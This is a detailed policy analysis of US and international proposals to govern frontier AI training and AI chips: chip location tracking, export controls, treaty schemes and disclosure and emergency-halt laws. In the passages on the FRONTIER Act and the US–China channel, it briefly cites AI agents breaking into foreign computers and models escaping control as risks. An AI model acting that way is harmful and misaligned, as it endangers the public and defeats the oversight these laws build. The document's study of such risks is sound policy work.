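The bill now close to passing in Congress is far more modest. The Chip Security Act aims to establish whether exported AI chips have gone to a country under a US arms embargo, or to another destination that the Commerce Secretary has named. The version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the annual defence bill on 28 June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the Secretary a choice of methods:

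- regular inspections or inventories where the chips are supposed to be;
- regular declarations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company or another organisation that the Secretary considers reliable;
- timing signals from a landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips.

The bill calls the declarations "attestations", but they are statements by people and involve no cryptography. An American company's declaration counts only if the company keeps the chips under continuous, secure control. The Secretary can set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, Microsoft might only have to sign a statement about its chips in Malaysia, while a local competitor might have to install location software.

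If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, its deadlines would fall as follows:

| Time allowed | What the Secretary must or may do | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the methods chosen | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Propose the regulations | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require a security method for exported chips | December 2027 |
| 2 years | Finish the first assessment of stronger methods | December 2028 |
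| 2 more years | Require those stronger methods, if the Secretary wants them | December 2030 |

The bill first introduced in the U.S. Congress was stricter and had a shorter deadline, requiring location verification within 180 days. The House Rules Committee's July 2025 *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* extended the deadline to a year. Later versions let inspections and declarations replace location software. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that the bill had changed only minimally on its way into the defence package.

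Inspections may prove to be the weakest option. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require surprise visits. An owner who knows the date can bring chips back for it or explain their absence in advance. Staffing is another weakness. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an estimate for an earlier version of the bill, the Congressional Budget Office expected the export bureau to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, costing $12 million through 2031. Ten people could process licences and reports, but they could hardly inspect data centres around the world, so companies would have to do most of the checking.

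The bill doesn't require a licence to train, and its requirements don't apply to chips in the United States. Even a perfect location system wouldn't reveal an unauthorised training run at an approved site. Foster, the Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, originally proposed rules that would also stop improperly licensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. He now plans to introduce that kind of requirement in a separate bill next year.

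### What NVIDIA told Foster

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had been far more positive in private, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said their reaction when he raised technical safeguards was "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

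Foster is promoting the bill, so his memory of a private conversation is not strong evidence by itself, but NVIDIA's own products support his account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can show which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some specialised cloud providers outside the United States to use the software, CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. NVIDIA said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips.

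This is still a small part of the installed stock, and the software depends on co-operation. Korea JoongAng Daily cites a TechCrunch report that Fleet Intelligence sends no data directly to NVIDIA and can't identify smuggled chips on its own. It is therefore fair to say that compulsory tracking is untested on a large scale against owners who want to evade it. The claim that it is infeasible is much less convincing, especially as the bill requires only techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law and lets the Secretary accept inspections instead.

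Cost is a weak objection to timing signals too. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in September that these signals were the cheapest option. Six companies that track sensitive shipments have also endorsed the bill, according to an NBC News story excerpted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. Their support carries less weight, since compulsory tracking could bring them business.

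### A security hole in every chip

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give attackers a new way into American chips, including those that allies use in important systems. Any added code can contain mistakes, and a mistake in widely used firmware would affect many data centres at once.

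Supporters answer that the bill needs neither a back door nor a remote off-switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". This claim overstates the bill's text, which says that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a kill switch or "geofencing", a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area. The clause limits what the bill requires but doesn't generally ban such devices.

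The harm an attacker could do also differs greatly between the mechanisms. A location check only has to return a signed answer, so an attacker who corrupted it might hide a chip or learn where it was. With offline licensing, an attacker who took control of the mechanism could shut down a hospital's computers or a country's main AI service, and one who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences to smugglers. CNAS proposes a public prize for finding flaws and a security module that would force owners to install fixes, but a system that can force updates on every owner is itself an attractive target for hackers.

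### Owners who tamper with their chips

Commercial chip security mostly protects a chip's owner from outsiders, but with an authorisation check the attacker may be the owner, who can keep the chip in a private laboratory and work on it for years. CNAS accepts that current security features need strengthening before governments can rely on them against such owners. Its intermediate goal is to make chips tamper-evident, so that an attack leaves permanent marks for an inspector to find. This would be useful in Malaysia, where inspectors might gain access, but much less useful in a Chinese military data centre. Chips there would have to be fully tamper-proof, which nobody has yet achieved for AI chips held by a hostile state.

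*The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation (a think tank that supports the bill), concedes that software and firmware checks are easier to fool than checks built into hardware. It argues that software and firmware checks still deter smuggling for large data centres, because the smuggler has to fake the location of thousands of chips.

This reply works best if each chip has to be physically tampered with separately. Suppose tampering costs $5,000 per chip, including the cost of chips ruined in the process. Tampering with 32,500 chips would then cost about $160 million, on top of the $1.3 billion needed to buy them at $40,000 each. That would discourage many dealers, but probably not a government determined to train a frontier model. If someone found a flaw that software alone could exploit, attacking each additional chip would cost almost nothing, and the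 deterrent would largely disappear.

### Chips already sold

New security features in silicon cannot be added to the millions of AI chips already in use. Some of these chips could receive a firmware update, but an owner with something to hide has strong reason to refuse it. NVIDIA could withhold support and later software from such owners, which would inconvenience them but not stop their chips from working. The Chip Security Act applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it gives the government little power over chips that stay where they are.

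Supporters can reply that old chips matter less each year. If the compute in frontier runs keeps growing at its recent rate, a run in four years will use about 375 times as much compute as one today, and a stock of unprotected H100s will be far too small for it. This helps a government that wants to keep rivals behind the frontier, but it is much less help to one that wants to stop anyone from training a model with today's most dangerous abilities, because the old chips could still train one.

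### Buyers' trust

Foreign customers may not want chips that the US government can track, let alone disable. The bill allows for this risk by letting the Secretary waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and enough foreign chips are available outside the controls.

CNAS proposes giving chipmakers better access to export markets if they build in approved security features. The Chip Security Act contains a weaker version, which requires the Secretary only to consider whether protected chips could go to more countries. A Malaysian cloud company that now waits for a licence might gladly accept a location check if it shortened the wait.

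It would have much more reason to object to Foster's next proposal, under which each advanced chip would have to verify a licence before connecting. Whoever issued the licences could then decide whether a foreign data centre worked at all. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mentions a possible safeguard, requiring several parties to approve a chip's authorisation cryptographically. If the United States, Japan and Malaysia all had to sign, Washington could not keep a chip running against the others' wishes, but it could still shut one down by refusing to sign. If any two signatures were enough, Washington could no longer disable a chip on its own, even a smuggled one.

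## Limiting training by international agreement

A government that licenses training controls only the companies within its reach. A developer can move abroad, or a foreign rival can keep training while domestic companies wait for permission. Belfield warns of "compute havens", countries whose lax rules would attract AI developers much as tax havens attract money. Supporters of a treaty conclude that national control only moves dangerous training elsewhere, so states have to agree on who may train.

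In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States alone stopped frontier training, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These are guesses about catching up with today's models, not about building a more dangerous one. A company that pauses alone likewise gives its competitors the lead.

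An agreement could take three main forms. States could license their own developers while an international body checked that each country's licensing system was good enough. Several states could set up a joint project and let only that project do the largest training runs. Or states could ban all training runs above a fixed size, including their own.

### An agency and a chip treaty

Belfield models his proposed International AI Agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957 and sets standards for nuclear facilities, inspects them and helps countries use nuclear energy. The new agency would do the same for frontier AI. National regulators would still approve or refuse each training run, and the agency would check that regulators and developers met common standards.

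Government institutes would start by testing models and comparing their methods, which would gradually become shared standards. An international agency would then monitor compliance remotely, and only later send inspectors to data centres. The IAEA also started small and did not agree its model for inspections until the early 1970s.

Belfield's agency would look at individual companies and data centres. In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed a lighter body that would instead certify whole countries, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. Certifying countries takes fewer inspectors but relies more on each government's honesty.

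Neither body could do much to a country that ignored it. Belfield therefore adds a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that don't comply with IAEA safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would likewise refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not certified. A state could regain access by complying. The restriction would cover only about one in 400,000 of the world's chips.

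Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, wanted to escape its regulator by moving to a country without training rules. It could register a company there within days, but it couldn't import the 97,500 chips it needs. The supplying countries would have to know where their chips were, so Belfield proposes a registry. Reports from NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start one. The last recorded holder of a missing chip would be responsible for it.

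### One project for the largest runs

Belfield's joint project would be a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, but he thinks the comparison is misleading. CERN's research has little military use, so rivals can work together there. His preferred model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with its allies and private contractors. The partners would share the cost, which he expects to be enormous. A frontier run in 2030 might take 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 2,000 times the 10^26 threshold in many licensing proposals.

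The project could limit frontier training to its members without a law against private training. Chipmakers would sell it the newest chips first, and perhaps eventually exclusively. Companies could buy each generation of chips once the project had moved on to the next, and use those chips to train smaller models or adapt the project's own.

Belfield concedes that going from perhaps four frontier projects to one allied project would concentrate power further. He answers that rising costs are concentrating it anyway, and that a project run by several democracies would be harder to misuse than one run by a single company or state, partly because it is difficult to hide a training run from partners. But he thinks the US government would probably make the final decisions, with allies entitled only to notice and consultation. They could object or leave, but they couldn't veto a run. He ranks the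 allied project as less feasible than a private or a purely national one.

China would stay outside the project, so a Chinese programme could continue. The project's safety benefits depend on its members having a large enough lead over China to take their time.

### A halt above 10^24 FLOP

Scher and his co-authors want nobody to train frontier models at all. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers have long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Their idea had a forerunner in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The MIRI draft sets these limits, which the authors describe as best guesses:

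| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval beforehand, then monitoring |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model older than the agreement | Prohibited |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

The ban starts at a hundredth of the usual licensing threshold and a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. A developer would reach it by training a model with ten billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens, which takes about 325 H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Like Belfield, Scher and colleagues use compute only as a stand-in for what a model can do. They set the limit low because they think setting it too high is far more dangerous than setting it too low. An international technical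 body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Runs in the middle band would need something very like a training licence from two rival governments. The developer's own government would report the run and give the technical body access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. If India joined, an Indian university would need American and Chinese consent to train a two-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

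The rules on chips would be as strict as those on training. Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit, bring it into a declared facility and submit a register, which it would then update at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Companies could keep their large data centres and go on running existing models there, under continuous monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger centre and use them remotely. If inspectors couldn't establish what some chips were being used for, the owner would have to switch them off.

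The draft sets the limit at 16 chips because so few can't do much damage quickly. Using 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Ten such clusters working together could reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten weeks if slow connections between them didn't slow the training, so the draft also forbids linking small clusters to evade the limit.

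Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The smallest training run they would ban needs only 325 chips for three months, and they doubt that governments could find a cluster that small from outside. They would rely on sales records, police work and informers to find it.

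Limiting compute also isn't enough if algorithms keep improving. The paper cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods as well. The paper admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and estimates that these restrictions would affect thousands or tens of thousands of researchers.

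A council would run the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, each with a veto. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the compute limits for 30 days without the council's approval. Members would answer violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. That phrase is broad enough to cover sabotage or a military strike. The halt might last for decades, until researchers could show they knew how to make superintelligence safe.

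### Who can afford to refuse

Access to chips is the main reward for joining in both Belfield's scheme and the MIRI draft. Under the MIRI draft, members could generally buy chips from one another, while outsiders who tried to buy them could expect to be refused. Selling chipmaking machines would require the council's unanimous consent, even between members, because a state might join, build factories and then leave.

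This puts pressure on countries that import their chips, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Stockpiling would relieve that pressure only temporarily, since today's chips will be too slow for frontier work in a few years.

China has much less to lose, because it can make some of its own chips. In 2024 Belfield judged that full self-sufficiency was years, if not decades, away. SMIC's rapid growth in 2026 doesn't prove him wrong, but China's incentive to join weakens as it needs fewer imported chips. He expects China to stay out of his proposed agency at first. China would then be in roughly the same position as under existing US export controls, except that it could regain access to American chips through certification.

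How much a country's refusal to sign matters depends on the agreement's design. Belfield mainly wants to keep unsupervised developers away from the frontier. Because the frontier keeps moving, a country with slower chips may fall further behind every year even if it never signs. The MIRI limit doesn't rise with the frontier, and any country with a few hundred H100-equivalents could exceed it, including one that makes mediocre chips or has kept old ones. Denying such a country new chips would not be enough, which is why the draft makes China a founding member and provides for tracking down existing chips and for forcible disruption.

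Taiwan poses a separate difficulty because TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing regards the island as part of China. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent that Taiwan, though not a party to the NPT, accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China discussed AI risks in 2026, but not who may train frontier systems. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* The next discussions were planned for November. The White House did not say when the channel would open, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what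 each side would disclose.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, consultant Paul Triolo says the two countries would likely use the channel if, for example, an AI agent from one broke into computers in the other. He points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The channel would be useful, but it would tell the other side about a system only after something had gone wrong.

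In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This resembles the first steps towards Belfield's agency, in which governments compare their testing methods. However, the exchange would concern the release of models rather than their training, and neither country would need the other's approval for anything.

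Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department announced its new restrictions on remote access to chips. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

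The aggregator BigGo Finance went further, reporting an agreement on "minimum guardrails" in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That claim is uncertain, because The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes promises of more cooperation but no major breakthrough. None of these reports mentions a compute limit, a duty to declare training runs or inspections of data centres.

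The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. China wants the United Nations to have the central role, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reports. The dialogue may still be a useful start, since Scher and colleagues would also begin with transparency and confidence-building measures before any ban.

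### Chips and uranium

The nuclear comparison is strongest between enriching uranium and training a model. To make a bomb from natural uranium, a country has to run it through thousands of centrifuges until it contains enough of the right isotope, much as a developer has to run data through thousands of chips for months to make a frontier model. In both cases few companies can make the equipment, the sites are large, and the same machines can be used for harmless or dangerous purposes. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapons material, and chips that train a small model can, in large enough numbers, train a frontier one.

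A limit on training compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve, whereas inspectors can use much the same limits on enriched uranium for decades because physics determines how much a simple bomb needs. Chips also soon become outdated, while uranium stays usable.

Nuclear inspectors watch a specialised industry, since ordinary businesses don't own centrifuges. But many businesses own or rent AI chips, so inspectors checking for AI training would have to watch machines that companies in every industry use. Those machines can switch from answering customers to training a model without any visible change to the building.

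A record like the NPT's might not be good enough for superintelligence. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving. Most people still consider the treaty a success because there might be many more nuclear states without it. Scher and colleagues wouldn't accept a similar record because they think a single superintelligence built outside the agreement would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. For Belfield, a few holdouts with weaker models would be a much smaller failure.

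Critics of an "IAEA for AI" also object that governments agreed in 1957 that nuclear weapons were dangerous, but don't agree about AI now. Belfield replies that the main powers already see AI as a security problem, and that tests of new models will provide the missing evidence. The incident channel gives his reply some support, but Trump's position in Shenzhen shows that seeing AI as a security problem is still far from accepting common limits.

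### Sovereignty, rivalry and unequal access

Few governments would welcome foreign inspectors into data centres that hold commercial and military secrets. Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control for years during the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons. Belfield would have inspectors check randomly chosen chips for tampering without reading the computation. The MIRI draft would keep inspectors from taking data away and use more automated checks at sensitive sites. These safeguards help protect secrets when inspectors only need to know how much computing took place. They help less when inspectors check compliance with the draft's list of approved training techniques, because somebody has to read the code to know which techniques it uses.

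Rivalry between the United States and China is a harder problem. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume the other is hiding chips, so they would let each gather its own intelligence. They admit that the United States would give up its technological lead, and that a country that still had its chips could quickly break the agreement. Destroying the chips might give other countries a decade's warning, but the world would lose the useful work those chips do.

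Rivals have accepted painful limits on their weapons before. Naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships under a 1922 treaty, and in 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each. One hidden battleship would not have decided a war, but many supporters of a treaty on AI training fear that a single secret training run could give a country a decisive advantage. If they are right, both the need for an agreement and the temptation to cheat are much greater.

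The NPT lets only five countries keep nuclear weapons, and many governments resent this. Belfield accepts that his chip agreement could cause similar resentment. He answers that certified countries would get chips, that his agency would share AI's benefits, and that American export controls already exclude some countries without offering them a way to regain access.

The MIRI draft's rules are formally more equal for its members, because nobody may train a model above the limit. But developers had already trained between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025 and could keep using them. A country without one could not train its own during the halt, so it would have to use an openly released model or depend on foreign companies for access.

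## Leaving training free and regulating disclosure and release

Licensing, export controls and a treaty would all let somebody refuse a training run before it starts. Opponents think nobody should have that power and would let developers train whatever they can afford. Developers would have to tell the government when a large run was under way and take precautions, and the government would intervene once a particular model proved dangerous or had done harm.

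Some who hold this view want much more regulation than others. President Trump prefers "self-policing". In September 2026 he signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The EU and California impose binding duties backed by fines, and several bills in Congress would add a power to halt a dangerous model. None of these laws or bills requires a developer to get permission before training a model.

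### The case against asking permission

To license a training run, a regulator must judge it in advance, and opponents of licensing doubt that anyone knows enough to do so. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write that people disagree about how to measure the risks, when they will arise and how to respond. They conclude that the chief task of regulation, at least for now, is to help the government and the public understand those risks. Disclosure rules start producing information about the risks straight away, whereas a licensing authority needs much of that information before it can decide which runs to allow.

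Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect that any dangerous properties that arise will probably do so during training, when they are hardest to detect. One of Belfield's reasons for licensing is similar. Their disagreement is about whether it would be worse to refuse a harmless run or to allow a dangerous one.

Other opponents fear central control. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that complete control over AI development is out of reach and says he would settle for "a modicum of order". He estimates that algorithms improve by about 400 per cent a year and expects the cost of any given ability to fall tenfold within roughly 12 months, so that ever smaller groups can afford it. He adds that one can argue against letting any group have complete control, and cites people as different as Senator Ted Cruz and a critic of "AI capitalism".

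If abilities spread that fast, a licence would keep a given ability from smaller developers for only a year or two. That delay might still be worth having. Ball himself wants rules for the frontier because the newest models show what many more people, including criminals, will soon be able to do.

Licensing could also end the open release of frontier models. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, often with very little computing power, so a developer who publishes the weights can't promise to monitor users or block harmful requests. A licence that required such promises would in effect ban open release. Ball thinks the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risks in 2025, though he accepts that this could change. But waiting for harm before acting works worst with open models, because nobody can recall the copies. A government that leaves training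 free has only one good opportunity to act against such a model, just before the developer publishes it.

The last common reason is competition. Ball warns that a fixed threshold will eventually cover small firms that can't afford to comply. A threshold that only requires reporting has the same problem, but a small firm can file a report much more easily than it can wait six months for permission.

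### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to most existing rules, because those rules regulate individual models. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid disasters.

They think the model is a poor target because AI products now combine several models with other software, and the risks depend on the combination. Counting the compute also raises questions that a statute has to settle exactly, such as whether to count the repeated work when a run fails partway and restarts from a saved copy. States could settle them differently. Developers would have a reason to stay just below the line, and regulators would have to audit training records to catch them. (Whether training compute is a good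 sign of danger in the first place is a separate dispute.)

The Carnegie paper would instead apply the law to any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research or compute. Regulators could then look at everything the company does, including how it protects secret algorithms and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. American law already regulates insurers and financial firms this way, because their risky products change too quickly for product-by-product rules.

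This is a good argument against approving runs one at a time, but not against licensing in general. Ball and Ramakrishnan say their trigger could come with lenient or strict requirements, and take no position on which. A government could use the trigger to decide which companies need a licence to train at all, much like the company licence Smith considers.

### Ball's private certifiers

Ball would give the job to several private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, because he thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly. A developer may ask a body of its choice to confirm that the company meets a heightened standard of care. If it does, the developer gets protection from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over customers' misuse of its models.

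Suppose a criminal uses a model made by Larkfield, the invented developer, to steal money from a bank, and the bank sues Larkfield for negligence. The law protects Larkfield if it has a certificate, but if it never applied for one, it has to defend itself in court. Larkfield may train models without a certificate.

The certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, and the government could see which approach worked best. Developers could simply pick the most lenient certifier, so Ball includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom". A harder problem is that the reward has little value to developers who are unlikely to be sued. If courts rarely hold developers responsible for what customers do, a company that finds the precautions expensive will not seek certification, and it may well be the company that most needs supervision.

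The protection also covers only misuse by customers. The certificate would not protect Larkfield if its own agents attacked someone during a test. The company therefore still has some reason to contain its models, but only because it could be sued after the damage is done.

### Compute thresholds without licences

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission has no power to approve or refuse the training run, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, impose fines, and require a developer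 to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

In the United States, the states have legislated first. California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. RAISE, as the legislature first passed it, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments brought it close to California's disclosure rules. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups it with the other two as a closely related safety law.

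| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Timing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing the model will | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; the heavier duties also need revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents | Model report by the time of release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
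| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, protection of weights and safety test results | Before and during training | None in the order itself |

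President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, was the American rule most directly concerned with training, because it required developers to report training runs they were still planning. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports covering plans for the next six months. It never finished the rule, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

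Larkfield plans to use 3 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days, so its run would pass the European threshold on day 3 and the American one on day 30. If it intends to sell the model in Europe, it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will pass the European threshold. Larkfield has just rented 97,500 chips for the run, so it knows this before training begins, and the Commission would hear about the run around the time it started, or earlier.

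California might not hear about the run until the model's release. Larkfield becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it begins the run, but its report on the new model isn't due until it offers the model to others. If it earns more than $500 million a year, it must also have a published safety framework and send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These duties give officials some view of what happens inside the company, but they don't set a date by which officials will learn of a particular run.

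### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not yet passed a comparable federal law. The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. They first released a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), rather than in June, as Crowell & Moring state.

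The bill covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or begun to. It then sorts developers by money over the previous three years:

- Every covered developer publishes a report on each new model by the time of release, and reports critical safety incidents.
- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending also publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and register with the Commerce Department.
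- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also keep an independent verification organisation, which can see their unredacted records at any time.

This partly follows the Carnegie paper's advice, since a company's duties depend on its size. But a company reaches the upper tiers only if it meets thresholds for both revenue and spending. A start-up that had spent $2 billion but had no revenue would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or undergo an audit, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

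The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) licenses the verification organisations rather than the developers. These organisations must show that they are independent of the AI industry. They can lose their licence if models they have verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. A lenient verifier therefore risks losing its licence, which answers part of the worry about Ball's certifiers.

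The verifiers apply a weaker standard, asking whether a developer has reduced the danger enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects enormous benefits could use that test to argue that a substantial chance of disaster is acceptable.

If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who may suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A catastrophic risk is a risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only cases where the model does this by helping to make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

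A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding, lasts 90 days, and can continue only if the Secretary makes a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal court in Washington. Ignoring an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully is a crime. Larkfield's rented cluster costs $4.7 million a day, so the maximum penalty is higher than the cost of leaving the chips idle.

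This power clearly covers training, since an order can suspend development, but using it takes expertise. According to the forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the new Commerce office would have to write rules, license verifiers, review incident reports and help the Secretary with emergency orders. Only the largest developers have a verifier, so for the others the office would depend mainly on what the companies themselves reported.

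Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. The original would stop states from imposing new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revision would leave stricter state laws in force. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and it does not show that strict disclosure rules for a few frontier companies would cost nearly as much.

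The revision would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These changes would give officials more information about training. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The published accounts mention no change to the emergency power, but Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

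### Who could stop what

The other three proposals also let officials or a judge halt a model, but they differ in how early.

| Proposal | Who decides | What they could stop | Does it reach training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary, with court review | Development, release or internal use | Yes |
| Senate draft | The federal government, with a right to go to court | Release of certain models | No, as reported |
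| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Operation of a model in an emergency | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use | Probably not |

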